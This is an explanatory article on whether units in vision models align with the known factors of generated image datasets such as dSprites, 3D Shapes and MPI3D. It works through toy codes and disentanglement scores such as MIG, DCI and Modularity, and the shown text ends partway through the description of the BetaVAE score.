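# Generated image datasets with known factors, and whether units in vision models align with those factors

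## What it means for a unit to track a factor

A vision model is a neural network that takes an image and turns it, layer by layer, into lists of numbers. It is hard to work out what those numbers stand for from photographs, because no complete record exists of how one photograph differs from another. For a generated dataset, a program picks values for a few properties, such as an object's shape, size, colour and position, and draws the matching picture, so every image comes with an exact list of those properties. In dSprites, a widely used generated dataset, each image shows one white shape on a black background, and only the shape, its size, its rotation and its position vary. Researchers can use these lists to check whether a particular number inside the model changes with one property of the image, several of them, or none.

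### From factor values to activations

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, describe the making of an image in two steps. The program first draws a list of values z from a probability distribution, and then produces an image x from z. The entries of z are the factors. In dSprites the second step is deterministic, so the same z always gives the same x; Locatello and colleagues also built variants in which chance enters the drawing, for instance by giving the shape a random colour that z does not contain. A model then maps x to an activation vector f(x), the outputs of one of its layers for that image. The whole chain runs z → x → f(x), and the question is how its last link relates to its first. (Other fields have other names for the entries of z: Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From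 superposition to sparse codes*, list sources, latent variables, features and concepts, among others.)

A unit is one coordinate of f(x). Depending on the model, it may be a neuron, a channel, or one latent variable of an autoencoder, which is a network that compresses an image into a short code and reconstructs the image from it. A direction is a weighted combination of units, such as half of the first plus half of the second, and corresponds to a line through the space of activation vectors. Every unit is a direction, with weight one on itself and zero on the others, but most directions are not units. To find out whether some direction encodes a factor, researchers usually train a linear probe, which means they leave the model unchanged and fit a weighted sum of its activations to the known factor values. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced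 the tool and reported that image classes become steadily easier to separate with linear probes from one layer to the next.

A unit is aligned with a factor when its activation changes with that factor and no other. If each unit in a representation is aligned with a different factor, the representation is disentangled.

Researchers wanted such a representation before the datasets existed. In *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations*, Higgins, Amos and colleagues (2018) trace the goal back at least to work by Jürgen Schmidhuber in 1992. Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012) gave it the form that later authors adopted in *Representation Learning*, a review of the field. They argued that light sources, object shapes and surface materials interact to produce an image, and that it is often hard to know in advance which of these factors a later task will need. A learner that becomes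 insensitive to lighting, for example, discards information about it. They therefore considered it safer to separate as many factors as possible while discarding as little information as is practical. They left open how to turn this into a training objective.

They wanted representations to separate the factors, but wrote little about single coordinates. *Deep Learning of Representations* (2013) came closer to that, proposing that a linear transformation should recover the factors, ideally using only a few elements of the representation. *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (Burgess, Higgins and colleagues, 2018) then held that single latent units should be sensitive to changes in single factors and relatively insensitive to changes in the others.

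Most attempts to achieve this without giving the model any factor values build on the variational autoencoder (VAE). Its encoder turns an image into a mean and a spread for each latent variable, and its decoder is trained to reconstruct the image from a random sample with those means and spreads. The means usually serve as the units of f(x). Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises encodings that differ from a standard bell curve centred on zero. The β-VAE multiplies that penalty by a number β, usually above 1, which limits how much information the latent variables can hold. According to Burgess and colleagues, well-chosen values of β give more disentangled codes, though often with less accurate reconstructions.

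Researchers have not settled on one definition, as *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation* (2024) notes, but they do share terms for three properties. *Modularity* means that each unit captures at most one factor. *Compactness* means that each factor has a single unit that captures all of it. *Explicitness* means that the representation keeps the information about all the factors, and some authors also require that a linear probe can recover it. Higgins and colleagues found that every earlier approach favoured modularity, but that the approaches differed on compactness. *Mechanistic Independence* (2025) instead requires that changing one component of the code alter the decoded image exactly as changing the matching factor or factors would.

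### Four small codes

Toy cases make the differences easier to see. Take two factors, A and B, each equal to 0 or 1 with even odds and independent of each other. Say that A is 1 for a red object and 0 for a blue one, and that B is 1 for a square and 0 for a circle. There are then four kinds of image, all equally common, and a model might encode them in any of these ways:

- Aligned: u1 = A, u2 = B.
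- Rotated: u1 = A + B, u2 = A − B.
- Redundant: u1 = u2 = A, u3 = u4 = B.
- Mixed: u1 = 2A + B, while u2 is pure noise.

| Image | Aligned | Rotated | Redundant | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| blue circle (A=0, B=0) | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, noise |
| blue square (A=0, B=1) | 0, 1 | 1, −1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 1, noise |
| red circle (A=1, B=0) | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 2, noise |
| red square (A=1, B=1) | 1, 1 | 2, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 3, noise |

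In the rotated code, neither unit tracks one factor. A red circle and a blue square both give u1 = 1, so for half of all images the first unit determines neither colour nor shape. The two units together still determine both factors, since A = (u1 + u2)/2 and B = (u1 − u2)/2. When plotted, the aligned code puts the four images at the corners of a square, and the rotated code puts them at the corners of a larger square standing on one corner. The two rotated units are uncorrelated because A and B have equal variance, so a check for correlated units would not detect the mixing.

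A code can be written as a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by its feature's value. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) states that, in general, all such codes with directions at right angles to one another are equivalent for anything that reads them by weighted sums. In the rotated code here, colour contributes along (1, 1) and shape along (1, −1), which are at right angles, so a next layer that starts with a weighted sum could use this code just as well as the aligned one.

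The redundant code, by contrast, is modular because all four of its units are clean, but it is not compact because it uses two units for each factor. In the mixed code, the first unit takes a different value for each kind of image, and a simple rule decodes it. The object is red if u1 is at least 2 and square if u1 is odd, though a weighted sum cannot compute whether u1 is odd.

### Presence, direction and unit

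Three questions about a factor are easy to confuse: whether it is present in the activations at all, whether it has its own direction, and whether it has its own unit.

A factor is present in a code if some rule, however complicated, can recover it from f(x). All four codes meet this requirement. It is a weak one, because the raw pixels also meet it, except where rendering the image destroyed the information. For example, a square looks the same after a 90-degree turn, and one object can hide another. Meeting the requirement shows only that the network has kept the information about the factor.

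Having a direction is a stricter condition. Some fixed weighted sum of the units must rise and fall with the factor and stay the same when the other factors change. The aligned, rotated and redundant codes all meet this condition, so a linear probe scores perfectly on each, and its score cannot be used to distinguish them. The mixed code does not meet it, because every multiple of u1 contains half as much of B as of A. The best weighted sum accounts for 80 per cent of the variance of A and 20 per cent of that of B.

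Many probes are classifiers, which apply a cut-off to the weighted sum. On the mixed code, a cut-off at 1.5 separates red from blue without error, while the best cut-off for shape is right three times in four. But the weighted sum that separates the colours still changes whenever the shape does, so 100 per cent accuracy from a classifier probe does not establish that the factor has a direction to itself.

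A factor has its own unit only if that direction coincides with one of the model's coordinates. The aligned code meets this condition, and the redundant code meets it with two units for each factor. The rotated and mixed codes do not meet it. The standard scores for the four codes do not simply follow from whether they meet this condition.

Definitions of disentanglement differ over which of these they require. The rotated code fails the definition that Burgess and colleagues use, because both units respond to both factors. It passes the formal definition of Higgins and colleagues, which requires the space to split into independent parts, each affected by changes in only one factor. They say explicitly that the parts need not line up with the coordinates. The rotated code meets this requirement because a change of colour moves the point along (1, 1) and a change of shape moves it along (1,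 −1).

They also give a reason for letting a factor take up more than one dimension. Their example is a grid world in which one object moves and changes colour along a circular scale of hues. A natural code for hue places it on a circle, which needs two coordinates, so it is arguably wrong to expect one unit to track it. When they trained a VAE variant on images of this world, it gave each factor one axis and lost the circularity.

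The same distinction arises in larger networks. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues studied a network trained on handwritten digits and the photograph classifier AlexNet. They collected the held-out images that most strongly activated individual units, and did the same for random directions in activation space. Both sets of images looked equally coherent, so they concluded that the meaning lies in the space as a whole and not in the individual units. This conclusion doesn't dispute that the information is present. The test was also lenient, because it relied on people seeing a resemblance among the images. *Network Dissection* (2017) proposed a stricter test, which counts the recognisable visual concepts that match single axes before and after a random rotation of the activations. The count should stay the same if meaningful directions are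 everywhere, whereas a fall would mean that training had settled on a special set of axes. Known factors allow an even stricter comparison, because the program that generates the images records the correct factor values for each one.

### Why labels depend on units

A factor with a clean direction is good enough for many purposes, but not for labelling a network's units one by one. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) describes *Network Dissection* as perhaps the first automated method for labelling units in vision models. *Network Dissection* took its labels from a fixed list of concepts, which *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) replaced with free descriptions. With either method, labelling a unit "red" amounts to claiming that the unit tracks redness.

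Suppose someone labels each unit in the rotated code by the images that excite it most. The first unit gets the label "red square" and the second gets "red circle". These labels describe the top images correctly, but they omit the first unit's half-strength response to every red circle and every blue square. They also don't show that the sum of the two units measures only colour. Editing is less precise in the rotated code too, because setting u1 to zero corrupts both colour and shape. In the aligned code, the same edit erases colour and leaves shape intact.

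Mixed units, also called polysemantic units, respond to several factors or features, and some labelling methods try to account for them. *Beyond Top Activations* describes one method that searches for logical combinations such as "cat OR dog", and another that writes a unit as a weighted sum of concepts. For the first rotated unit, "red OR square" would correctly mark where the unit is active but miss that it is twice as active for red squares. The weighted sum "red + square" would be exact. Such labels are readable with two factors but quickly become harder to read as more are added. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025) points out that labelling with single concepts was never designed for units that match several.

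A rotated code has as many units as factors, so another rotation can realign the units with the factors. Superposition is harder to undo because the network stores more features than it has units, as directions that overlap. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates this with three colours in a two-dimensional space. Spread evenly, the three directions lie 120 degrees apart, so a full reading of one colour also produces a reading of minus one half on each of the others, and no rotation can give every colour its own axis. Elhage and colleagues argue that a network can tolerate such interference when its features are sparse, meaning absent from most inputs, as elephants are from most photographs. The factors of a generated dataset are typically dense, because every image has some colour and some position.

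The usual tool for undoing superposition is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network trained to rewrite an activation vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each direction's coefficient is called an SAE latent, and researchers hope each latent will match a single feature more closely than the model's own units do. Klindt and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that sparse coding can recover the features, up to a reordering, if they are sparse enough and the network represents them linearly.

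## The datasets and what each one controls

Much of the published work on whether units match factors uses three generated datasets: dSprites, 3D Shapes and MPI3D. Each image shows one object. Each factor has a fixed set of values, and each dataset contains one image for every combination of them, so the number of images is the product of the number of values for each factor.

### One object, every combination

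Each dSprites image shows a white square, ellipse or heart at one of 6 sizes, 40 rotations, 32 horizontal positions and 32 vertical positions. That makes 3 × 6 × 40 × 32 × 32 = 737,280 images, each 64 × 64 pixels. *dSprites* (Matthey, Higgins and colleagues, 2017) lists colour as a sixth factor, but the only colour is white. No unit can track a factor that never changes, so later papers usually count five. The dataset's creators chose the smallest steps between factor values that still changed the pixels, and they added no noise. They stored the images in a fixed order, so an image's place in the file determines its factor values.

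*3D Shapes Dataset* (Burgess and Kim, 2018) added colour and depth. Its images show an object on a floor in front of a wall, with 10 hues each for floor, wall and object, 8 sizes, 4 shapes and 15 orientations between −30 and 30 degrees. These combine to give 480,000 images.

MPI3D contains both photographs and rendered images. Gondal, Wüthrich and colleagues (2019), in *On the Transfer of Inductive Bias from Simulation to the Real World*, built a closed, evenly lit box in which a robot arm holds up a 3D-printed object in front of three cameras at different heights. A rotating table changes the background colour, and two of the arm's joints each move through 180 degrees in 40 steps. The researchers photographed every combination of the seven factors. They then rendered the whole set twice from the box's design files, once as realistically as they could and once in a simplified style.

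| Dataset | Number of values of each factor | Images |
|---|---|---|
| dSprites | shape 3, size 6, rotation 40, horizontal position 32, vertical position 32 | 737,280 |
| 3D Shapes | floor hue 10, wall hue 10, object hue 10, size 8, shape 4, orientation 15 | 480,000 |
| MPI3D, first three versions | object colour 6, object shape 6, object size 2, camera height 3, background colour 3, arm joints 40 and 40 | 1,036,800 in each |
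| MPI3D-complex | object colour 4, object shape 4, the rest as above | 460,800 |
| Falcor3D | light intensity 5, light position 6 × 6 × 6, camera position 6 × 6 × 6 | 233,280 |
| Isaac3D | object shape 3, arm position 8 × 5, camera height 4, object size 4, light intensity 4, light direction 6, object colour 4, wall colour 4 | 737,280 |

Papers give two different totals for MPI3D because there is a fourth version. According to the *Dataset Card for MPI3D-complex*, this version contains photographs of a coffee cup, a tennis ball, a croissant and a beer cup, in four colours, taken with the same robot platform. It has four shapes and four colours instead of six of each, which reduces the total from 1,036,800 images to 460,800. *Disentanglement via Latent Quantization* (Hsu, Dorrell and colleagues, 2023) uses this version but calls it simply MPI3D in its tables, so its scores and those of Gondal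 and colleagues come from different images.

Multiplying the counts together catches some misprints but not all. Gondal and colleagues report four object shapes but name six. Only six fits their total, since four would give 691,200 images. Hsu and colleagues list 3D Shapes with 10 orientations and 15 wall colours, but the dataset's own page lists 15 orientations and 10 wall hues. The product is 480,000 either way, so finding this error requires checking the original page. Even a correct total does not identify a dataset, because Isaac3D, a rendered set with a robot arm and nine factors, has exactly as many images as dSprites.

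The photographed and rendered versions of MPI3D share all their factor values, so they can be used to test how well results on rendered images carry over to photographs. Gondal and colleagues trained 270 models, using six kinds of VAE, five settings of each, three random seeds and three versions of the data. Models trained on rendered images separated the factors of the photographs poorly, so rendered images seem a poor substitute for training on photographs. They do seem a fair guide to which method and settings to try. The choice that did best on the realistic renderings beat a randomly chosen one on photographs 72 per cent of the time, where chance would give 50. For the simplified renderings the figure was 78 per cent, which surprised the researchers.

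### What the full grid builds in

When every combination appears exactly once, the factors of a randomly drawn image are independent. Hearts appear in a third of all dSprites images, a third of those with the largest shapes, and a third of those with the shape at the far left. This makes scoring easier. If a unit's activation depends on both the size and the shape of the object, the link between them must come from the network, because size and shape are independent in the data.

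The grid also keeps every factor dense and every value equally common. It therefore has no rare cases and lacks the sparse features that superposition depends on.

A complete grid contains every combination of factor values, so no new ones are left for testing. The *Dataset Card for MPI3D-complex* gives this as the reason the dataset has no official split into training and test images. Hsu and colleagues follow earlier work by training on the entire dataset and scoring on 10,000 images sampled from it. This shows how a network arranges images it has already seen, but not whether the same units would still correspond to the same factors for a combination of, say, colour and shape that was missing from training.

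A researcher can create such a gap by holding out images. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) take the two factors with the most values, number the values of each, and hold out every image whose two numbers have an odd sum. On a grid with one factor on each axis, the held-out combinations form the black squares of a chessboard. The images used to fit a linear probe then include every value of both factors, but only half of the pairs.

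Plain backgrounds make some of these sets easier than one might expect. Kutluozen and colleagues also shrank the images to 32 by 32 pixels and predicted the factors from weighted sums of the raw pixels, without any network. On 3D Shapes, the sums accounted for 99.8 per cent of the variance of the factors, excluding shape, whose values have no natural order. They accounted for 64 per cent on the realistic renderings of MPI3D and 50 per cent on dSprites. A successful linear probe on 3D Shapes is therefore weak evidence that a network has done anything useful to the image. Testing whether single units track single factors is still informative on 3D Shapes, because no single pixel tracks, for example, the size of the object.

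Some variants of dSprites add variation that no factor records, which is almost absent from the original sets. Gondal and colleagues describe one variant with random noise in the background and another whose background is a randomly tinted patch of Edvard Munch's painting *The Scream*, with the shape drawn by inverting the patch's colours. A model of these images has to use part of its code to represent the background or learn to ignore it.

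### Rotation, hue and other awkward factors

The generating program stores each factor as a number, but the factor's visible effect in the image does not always vary along a line.

Rotation in dSprites is the clearest case of a label that the image doesn't always determine. The dataset stores 40 equally spaced angles from 0 to 2π, including both ends, so neighbouring values are about 9.2 degrees apart. A square turned by ten steps has rotated about 92.3 degrees, which looks the same as a turn of 2.3 degrees. The labels are then a quarter of the range apart, while the pictures differ by a few pixels at most. An ellipse has the same problem after a half turn, and only the heart needs a full turn to look the same again. In practice, the image determines the labelled rotation for just a third of the dataset. A model can therefore get a low score for rotation because of the squares and ellipses,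 however well it represents what is visible.

The symmetry also makes the visible effect of rotation depend on shape. As the labelled angle goes through one full turn, a unit that follows the object's visible tilt repeats its cycle four times for a square, twice for an ellipse and once for a heart. Its relation to the rotation label therefore changes with the shape, so it may score as a mixed unit even though visible tilt is a sensible thing to track.

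MPI3D avoids this. Its printed objects are also symmetrical, but Gondal and colleagues note that the axes of symmetry never line up with the joints of the arm, so every joint movement is visible in the image. In 3D Shapes, the orientation factor covers only 60 degrees, and Hsu and colleagues describe it as the orientation of the camera. Turning the camera also shifts the walls, so the angle is visible even when the object is a sphere.

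Circular factors cause a separate difficulty, even if every shape is a heart. The rotations 0 and 2π are the same angle at opposite ends of the scale. A unit whose activation rose steadily with the angle would have to drop suddenly from its highest value to its lowest as the object completed its turn, and a smooth network cannot do that for two nearly identical images. Hue is also circular, as in the grid world described earlier, so the three hue factors among the six in 3D Shapes have the same problem. Kutluozen and colleagues found the effect in their earlier test set of cartoon faces. When they plotted a linear probe's predictions of hue against the true values, the points bent away from the line at both ends.

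One remedy is to code a circular factor as the sine and cosine of its angle, which change smoothly all the way round. This leaves open whether the sine and cosine should each have a unit, or whether the pair should count as a single factor that occupies a plane.

Shape has no natural order. A program may store square, ellipse and heart as 1, 2 and 3, but an ellipse does not lie halfway between a square and a heart. Researchers can leave such factors out, use the arbitrary numbers anyway, or give each value its own yes-or-no variable (one-hot coding).

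These decisions can change a result. The main coding of Kutluozen and colleagues uses sines and cosines for circular factors and omits the unordered ones. The five varying factors of dSprites become five numbers, because rotation takes two and shape takes none. The six factors of 3D Shapes become eight numbers, and the seven of MPI3D become four. The researchers measured how much of the variation in a network's activations a weighted sum of these numbers could explain, and compared DINOv3, a vision transformer pretrained on images without labels, with untrained copies of it. On 3D Shapes, the explained share was 0.56 higher for the untrained copies. When the researchers kept the same images and networks but replaced the sines and cosines with plain index numbers and put shape back in, the share was 0.08 higher for the pretrained network.

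Colour can be divided into factors in many more ways. Duan, Matthey and colleagues (2019) point out in *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning* that people tend to think of colour as hue and saturation, while computers may store it as amounts of red, green and blue or in several other systems. These divisions are all valid, but a score that uses known factors penalises a model that learns any division other than the one the dataset's maker chose.

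The object colours of MPI3D show how this can happen. They are red, green, blue, white, olive and brown, which do not lie along a single scale. Three units that measured how much red, green and blue light the object reflects would together identify all six colours. Each would change only with object colour, so the code would be modular in the sense introduced earlier. But the red unit would have the same value for a red object as for a white one, and the green and blue units would have similar ties, so no unit would capture the whole factor and the code would not be compact. Whether that is a fault depends on whether one thinks of colour as one factor or three. Duan and colleagues would accept either answer, because they call a representation disentangled if it recovers the factors of any one plausible program that could have generated the data.

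Dataset designers also choose how many values each factor takes. Object size in MPI3D has two values, so a unit with only two states can track it perfectly, but a single unit would need many more states to track a joint with 40 positions. Hsu and colleagues' method, in which each unit can take only ten distinct values, beat earlier methods on most of their measures of modularity. They concede that they may have fitted it to benchmarks whose factors are also discrete and nearly free of noise, which could favour it. They note, however, that it also handled factors with up to 40 values by spreading them over several units, and they suggest that new benchmarks should include continuous factors.

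### When factors are correlated

Outside generated datasets, factors rarely vary independently. Large animals tend to have different shapes from small ones, and boats usually have water under them. In *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2021) introduced such correlations into the standard datasets by changing how often each image appeared in training, so that certain values of two factors tended to occur together. Across 4,260 models, they found that the learned representations reflected the correlations, with units that mixed the two linked factors.

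A small calculation suggests why. If two factors A and B each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.8, the sum A + B has variance 3.6 and the difference A − B only 0.4. A model with limited capacity can save information by coding the sum precisely and the difference roughly, since the difference is seldom far from zero. This gives the rotated code from the earlier example an advantage. When the factors are independent and have equal variance, the sum and difference also have equal variance, so this particular advantage disappears.

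Correlation also complicates the scoring. If a unit equals A exactly, it also predicts 64 per cent of the variance of B on images where A and B have a correlation of 0.8. A score computed on those images could therefore classify a unit that encodes only A as mixed. With generated data, researchers can avoid this problem by training on the correlated images and computing the score on the balanced grid, which is seldom possible with photographs.

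Träuble and colleagues found that they could undo the mixing either by giving the model some weak supervision during training or by correcting it afterwards with a small number of factor labels. Both methods need information beyond the correlated images. A method that separates the factors on a balanced grid may therefore fail to separate them in ordinary photographs.

### CLEVR and scenes with several objects

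Each object in a CLEVR image has its own list of factor values, whereas everything so far assumes one list per image. Johnson, Hariharan and colleagues (2016) introduced CLEVR to test systems that answer questions about pictures, such as how many metal cubes are in view. Each image shows three to ten objects. An object is a cube, sphere or cylinder, small or large, rubber or metal, in one of eight colours, and it has its own position.

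The program that draws a CLEVR scene keeps a complete record of it, but the record is a set of objects whose number varies between scenes. A scene with four objects, for example, has four shapes and four colours. Nothing in the image determines which object is first, so "the colour of object 1" is not a factor that a unit could track.

One way around this is to ask only whether an attribute is present, such as whether the image contains anything red or any sphere. Every scene then has yes-or-no answers to the same list of questions. The share of scenes with a yes answer depends on how specific the question is. If the program chooses each object's attributes independently and with equal probability, something red appears in about 33 per cent of scenes with three objects and 74 per cent of scenes with ten. A sphere appears in about 70 and 98 per cent. A large red metal cube, one of 96 possible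 combinations, appears in only about 3 to 10 per cent. CLEVR can therefore supply fairly sparse features, which the single-object grids lack.

A list of attributes doesn't record which attributes belong to the same object. A scene with a red cube and a blue sphere gets the same colour and shape labels as one with a blue cube and a red sphere. Labelling whole combinations distinguishes the two scenes, but it replaces the separate factors of colour and shape with 96 specific kinds of object. Neither version records position.

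The other way is to use a network that turns an image into several activation vectors, known as slots, and whose training encourages each slot to describe one object. The order of the slots is as arbitrary as the order of the objects, so the researcher has to match slots to objects before computing any score. In one experiment in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention*, Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues (2020) had the network predict an object's attributes and position from each slot. They measured how badly each prediction fitted each object in the scene, then used the Hungarian algorithm to find the one-to-one matching with the smallest total misfit. In the evaluation, they counted a prediction as correct only if shape, size, material and colour were all right and the position was within a set distance of the true one.

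After the matching, each pair of a slot and an object can be treated like an image in dSprites, with the slot as the activation vector and the object's attributes as the factor values. The score then depends on the quality of the matching. Matching by attributes and then scoring the same attributes somewhat favors the model, because the algorithm picks the pairing in which the attributes agree best. If the network also indicates which region of the image each slot covers, the researcher can match slots to objects by how much those regions overlap the objects' true outlines, and use the attributes only for the score.

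### Photorealistic scenes and paired styles

Networks trained on photographs may behave oddly on a white heart against a black background, which resembles little in their training data. *PUG: Photorealistic Unreal Graphics* (Bordes, Shekhar and colleagues, 2023) offers more realistic images, rendered with the Unreal Engine, which is used to make video games. Its animal set has 215,040 images, covering every combination of 70 animals, 64 backgrounds, 3 sizes, 4 textures and 4 camera orientations. Because this is again a full grid, the factors are independent and dense, but most of the variety now comes from the animals and backgrounds, which have no natural order. A single unit could hardly track "background" as it might track horizontal position, because it would have to give 64 unrelated scenes 64 different levels of activation. A unit for each background seems more natural to expect, and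 each of those would be inactive for most images.

SVG-World, which Kutluozen and colleagues built for their own experiments, gives up realism to control several objects at once. Its program draws cartoon scenes from 32 numbers between 0 and 1, of which 20 have an effect. Sixteen of these set the sideways position, depth, facing direction and skin hue of four people, and the other four set the sideways position and depth of two animals. The remaining 12 numbers are for shirt colours, which the program holds constant.

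A full grid of 20 factors would be impractical because even two values per factor would require 1,048,576 images, more than the first version of MPI3D contains. The researchers instead drew 10,000 lists of factor values at random, choosing each value independently. The factors are still dense, and positions can take any value within their range. Skin hue covers only a small part of the colour circle, so it never wraps round.

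Facing direction is the one value not drawn continuously. The program divides the range from 0 to 1 into quarters and draws the person facing one of four ways, so the image does not show where in a quarter the number lay. Even a perfect reading of the image could recover at most 15/16 (about 94 per cent) of the number's variance. The main experiments use only the 12 positions.

Each person and animal in SVG-World stays in its own lane. The lane identifies the object, so no matching is needed and "the depth of the second person" is a well-defined factor. But the lanes also make the dataset a weak test of whether a network keeps each object's attributes together. In a harder version of their cartoon faces, Kutluozen and colleagues let two faces appear anywhere and numbered them from left to right. Linear probes recovered the factors much less well than with one face. The numbering may be part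 of the reason, because the two faces swap all their labels when one passes the other, even though the image hardly changes.

This dataset is the first in its family to draw scenes with several objects in two styles. The program draws each layout once as AquaWorld, where the animals are a dolphin and a turtle, and once as WestWorld, where they are two horses. The positions stay the same while almost everything else changes. A researcher can therefore fit a linear probe for, say, the depth of the first animal in one style and test it unchanged on the other. If the probe still works, the network represents depth in a way that is shared across the two styles. If it fails, the direction it found was at least partly specific to the first style, even if the probe was accurate there.

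## How unit-to-factor scores are computed and where they mislead

To score a model on one of these datasets, a researcher passes several thousand images through it and records the factor values and activations for each. Most scores are then computed in two steps. The first step fills in a table with one row per unit and one column per factor, where each entry measures how closely the unit and factor are related. The second step reduces the table to a single number. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020), in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, studied the two steps separately and found that changing either one could alter the ranking of the models.

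### Filling in the table

The usual entry is mutual information, which builds on entropy. Entropy, written H(z), measures how uncertain a factor's value is before anyone looks at the model. A factor with two equally likely values has an entropy of 1 bit, and one with 32 has 5 bits. The mutual information between a unit u and a factor z is the amount by which knowing u reduces that uncertainty:

I(u; z) = H(z) − H(z | u)

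The last term is the average uncertainty about z that remains once u is known. Mutual information is zero if the unit and the factor are independent, and it equals H(z) if the unit's activation determines the factor's value. It does not depend on the shape of the relation, so a unit whose activation rises with size along a curve gets the same entry as one whose activation rises in a straight line.

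Activations are continuous, so researchers usually sort them into bins and count how often each bin occurs with each factor value. Locatello and colleagues did this with 10,000 images and 20 bins.

Another way to fill in the table is to train a regressor to predict one factor from all the units, then measure how much its predictions depend on each unit. One common choice is the Lasso, a linear regression with a penalty that pushes small weights to zero. A unit's importance is the size of its weight. Another is a set of decision trees, where a unit's importance is how much splitting the images by its activation improves the predictions.

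Mutual information and regressor weights can differ even when both are computed correctly. If two units are identical, each has the same mutual information with the factor, because mutual information is computed for one unit at a time. A regressor is fitted to both units together, so it can split its weight between them or put it all on one.

### Reducing it to a number

The mutual information gap (MIG) takes the columns of the table one at a time. For each factor, it finds the two units with the most information about it:

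MIG for one factor = (highest I − second-highest I) / H(z)

The overall score is the average over factors. It is high if, for every factor, one unit is far more informative than any other.

SAP (separated attribute predictability) also averages the gap between the best and second-best units across factors, but it rates each unit by how well it predicts the factor. The rating is the share of the factor's variance that a straight-line fit on that unit explains (R²), or the classification accuracy if the factor has no natural order.

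Modularity goes along the rows. For each unit, it compares the factor the unit is most informative about with all the others. With K factors,

Modularity of one unit = 1 − (sum of I² over the other factors) / ((K − 1) × highest I²)

and the final score is a plain average over units.

DCI gives three numbers, called disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. Eastwood and Williams proposed it in 2018, and Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022), in *DCI-ES*, later restated and extended it. For disentanglement, divide each entry in a unit's row by the row's total, which gives shares p₁ to p_K that add up to 1. Then

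Disentanglement of one unit = 1 + (p₁ log p₁ + … + p_K log p_K)

with logarithms to base K. The part in brackets is minus the entropy of the shares, so the result is 1 if the unit matters for just one factor and 0 if it matters equally for all of them. The overall score is an average that weights each unit by its share of all the importance in the table, so units that matter little count for little.

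Completeness repeats the calculation on the columns, with logarithms to base L, the number of units. It is 1 if only one unit contributes to predicting the factor and 0 if all units contribute equally. Informativeness measures how well the regressor predicts the factors. Eastwood and Williams reported the prediction error, whereas Eastwood and colleagues subtracted it from 1 so that higher is better.

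In the terms introduced earlier, the disentanglement and Modularity scores measure modularity, while the completeness, MIG and SAP scores measure compactness. Many papers nonetheless report MIG as a score for "disentanglement".

### Scoring the four toy codes

The four small codes show how much this matters. Each code has two factors, colour (A) and shape (B), with 1 bit of entropy each. To keep the arithmetic short, mutual information can replace importance in DCI.

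In the aligned code, u1 has 1 bit about A and none about B, and u2 the reverse. Every score is 1.

In the rotated code, each unit determines both factors for half of all images and neither for the other half, so all four entries are 0.5 bit. No column has a gap, so MIG is 0. Each unit's two shares are both one half, so their entropy in base 2 is 1 and disentanglement is also 0.

The redundant code has two perfect units for each factor. The best and second-best units tie at 1 bit, so MIG is 0. Each unit is informative about only one factor, so disentanglement is 1. Completeness is 1 minus the entropy of the shares in a column. Those shares are one half, one half, zero and zero, and their entropy in base 4 is 0.5, so completeness is 0.5.

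In the mixed code, u1 alone determines both factors, so it has 1 bit of information about each, and the noise unit has none. The gap is 1 in both columns, so MIG is 1. But u1's row is split evenly between the two factors, so disentanglement is 0.

| Code | MIG | SAP | Disentanglement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rotated | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Redundant | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
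| Mixed | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

MIG and DCI disentanglement rank the last two codes in opposite orders. For someone who wants to label units one by one, the redundant code is fine because every unit has a correct one-word label, and the mixed code is useless. MIG nevertheless scores the mixed code higher. Estermann, Marks and Yanik (2020), in *Robust Disentanglement of a Few Factors at a Time*, describe this as a weakness of MIG and therefore also report DCI disentanglement.

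The rotated code scores zero throughout, although a linear probe recovers both factors from it perfectly. Two units of pure noise would also have a MIG of 0. A low score therefore doesn't show that the factors are missing from a layer, or even that they lack separate directions. Distinguishing these cases requires reporting informativeness alongside the other scores.

Modularity is unreliable for the noise unit in the mixed code. The true values of both its entries are zero, so the formula divides zero by zero. Estimates from a finite sample come out slightly above zero, perhaps 0.001 bit for one factor and 0.002 for the other. Modularity for that unit is then 1 − (0.001/0.002)² = 0.75, and the plain average over units gives it the same weight as the 0 for u1. In *Measuring Disentanglement*, Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues (2020) found that Modularity was too high in most of their experiments,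 which they attribute to this division by the highest entry.

They also review several attempts to fix MIG. One, MIG-sup, computes the gap along rows instead of columns and is meant to be used alongside MIG. It correctly gives u1 in the mixed code a 0, but the user has to decide which units are informative enough to include, which can change the result a lot. Another, JEMMIG, adds a penalty for everything the best unit contains besides the factor. Lower is better, and the four codes in the table score 0, 2, 1 and 1, in that order, before rescaling. This closes the loophole, but the redundant and mixed codes now tie, so a user who sees only the score cannot tell which of the two faults a model has.

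### Scores that hold a factor fixed

Some scores don't use the table and instead rely on the researcher choosing images by their factor values, which is easy when the dataset includes every combination of those values.

For the BetaVAE score, the researcher picks a factor at random and draws 64 pairs of images. The two images in each pair share the same value of that factor and vary in everything else. The researcher then computes how much each unit's activation differs between the two images, and averages the absolute difference over the 64 pairs. This average should be small if the unit tracks the fixed factor. After repeating this thousands of times, the researcher trains a linear classifier to predict from these averages which factor was fixed. The score is the classifier's accuracy, and random guessing among K factors gives 1/K.

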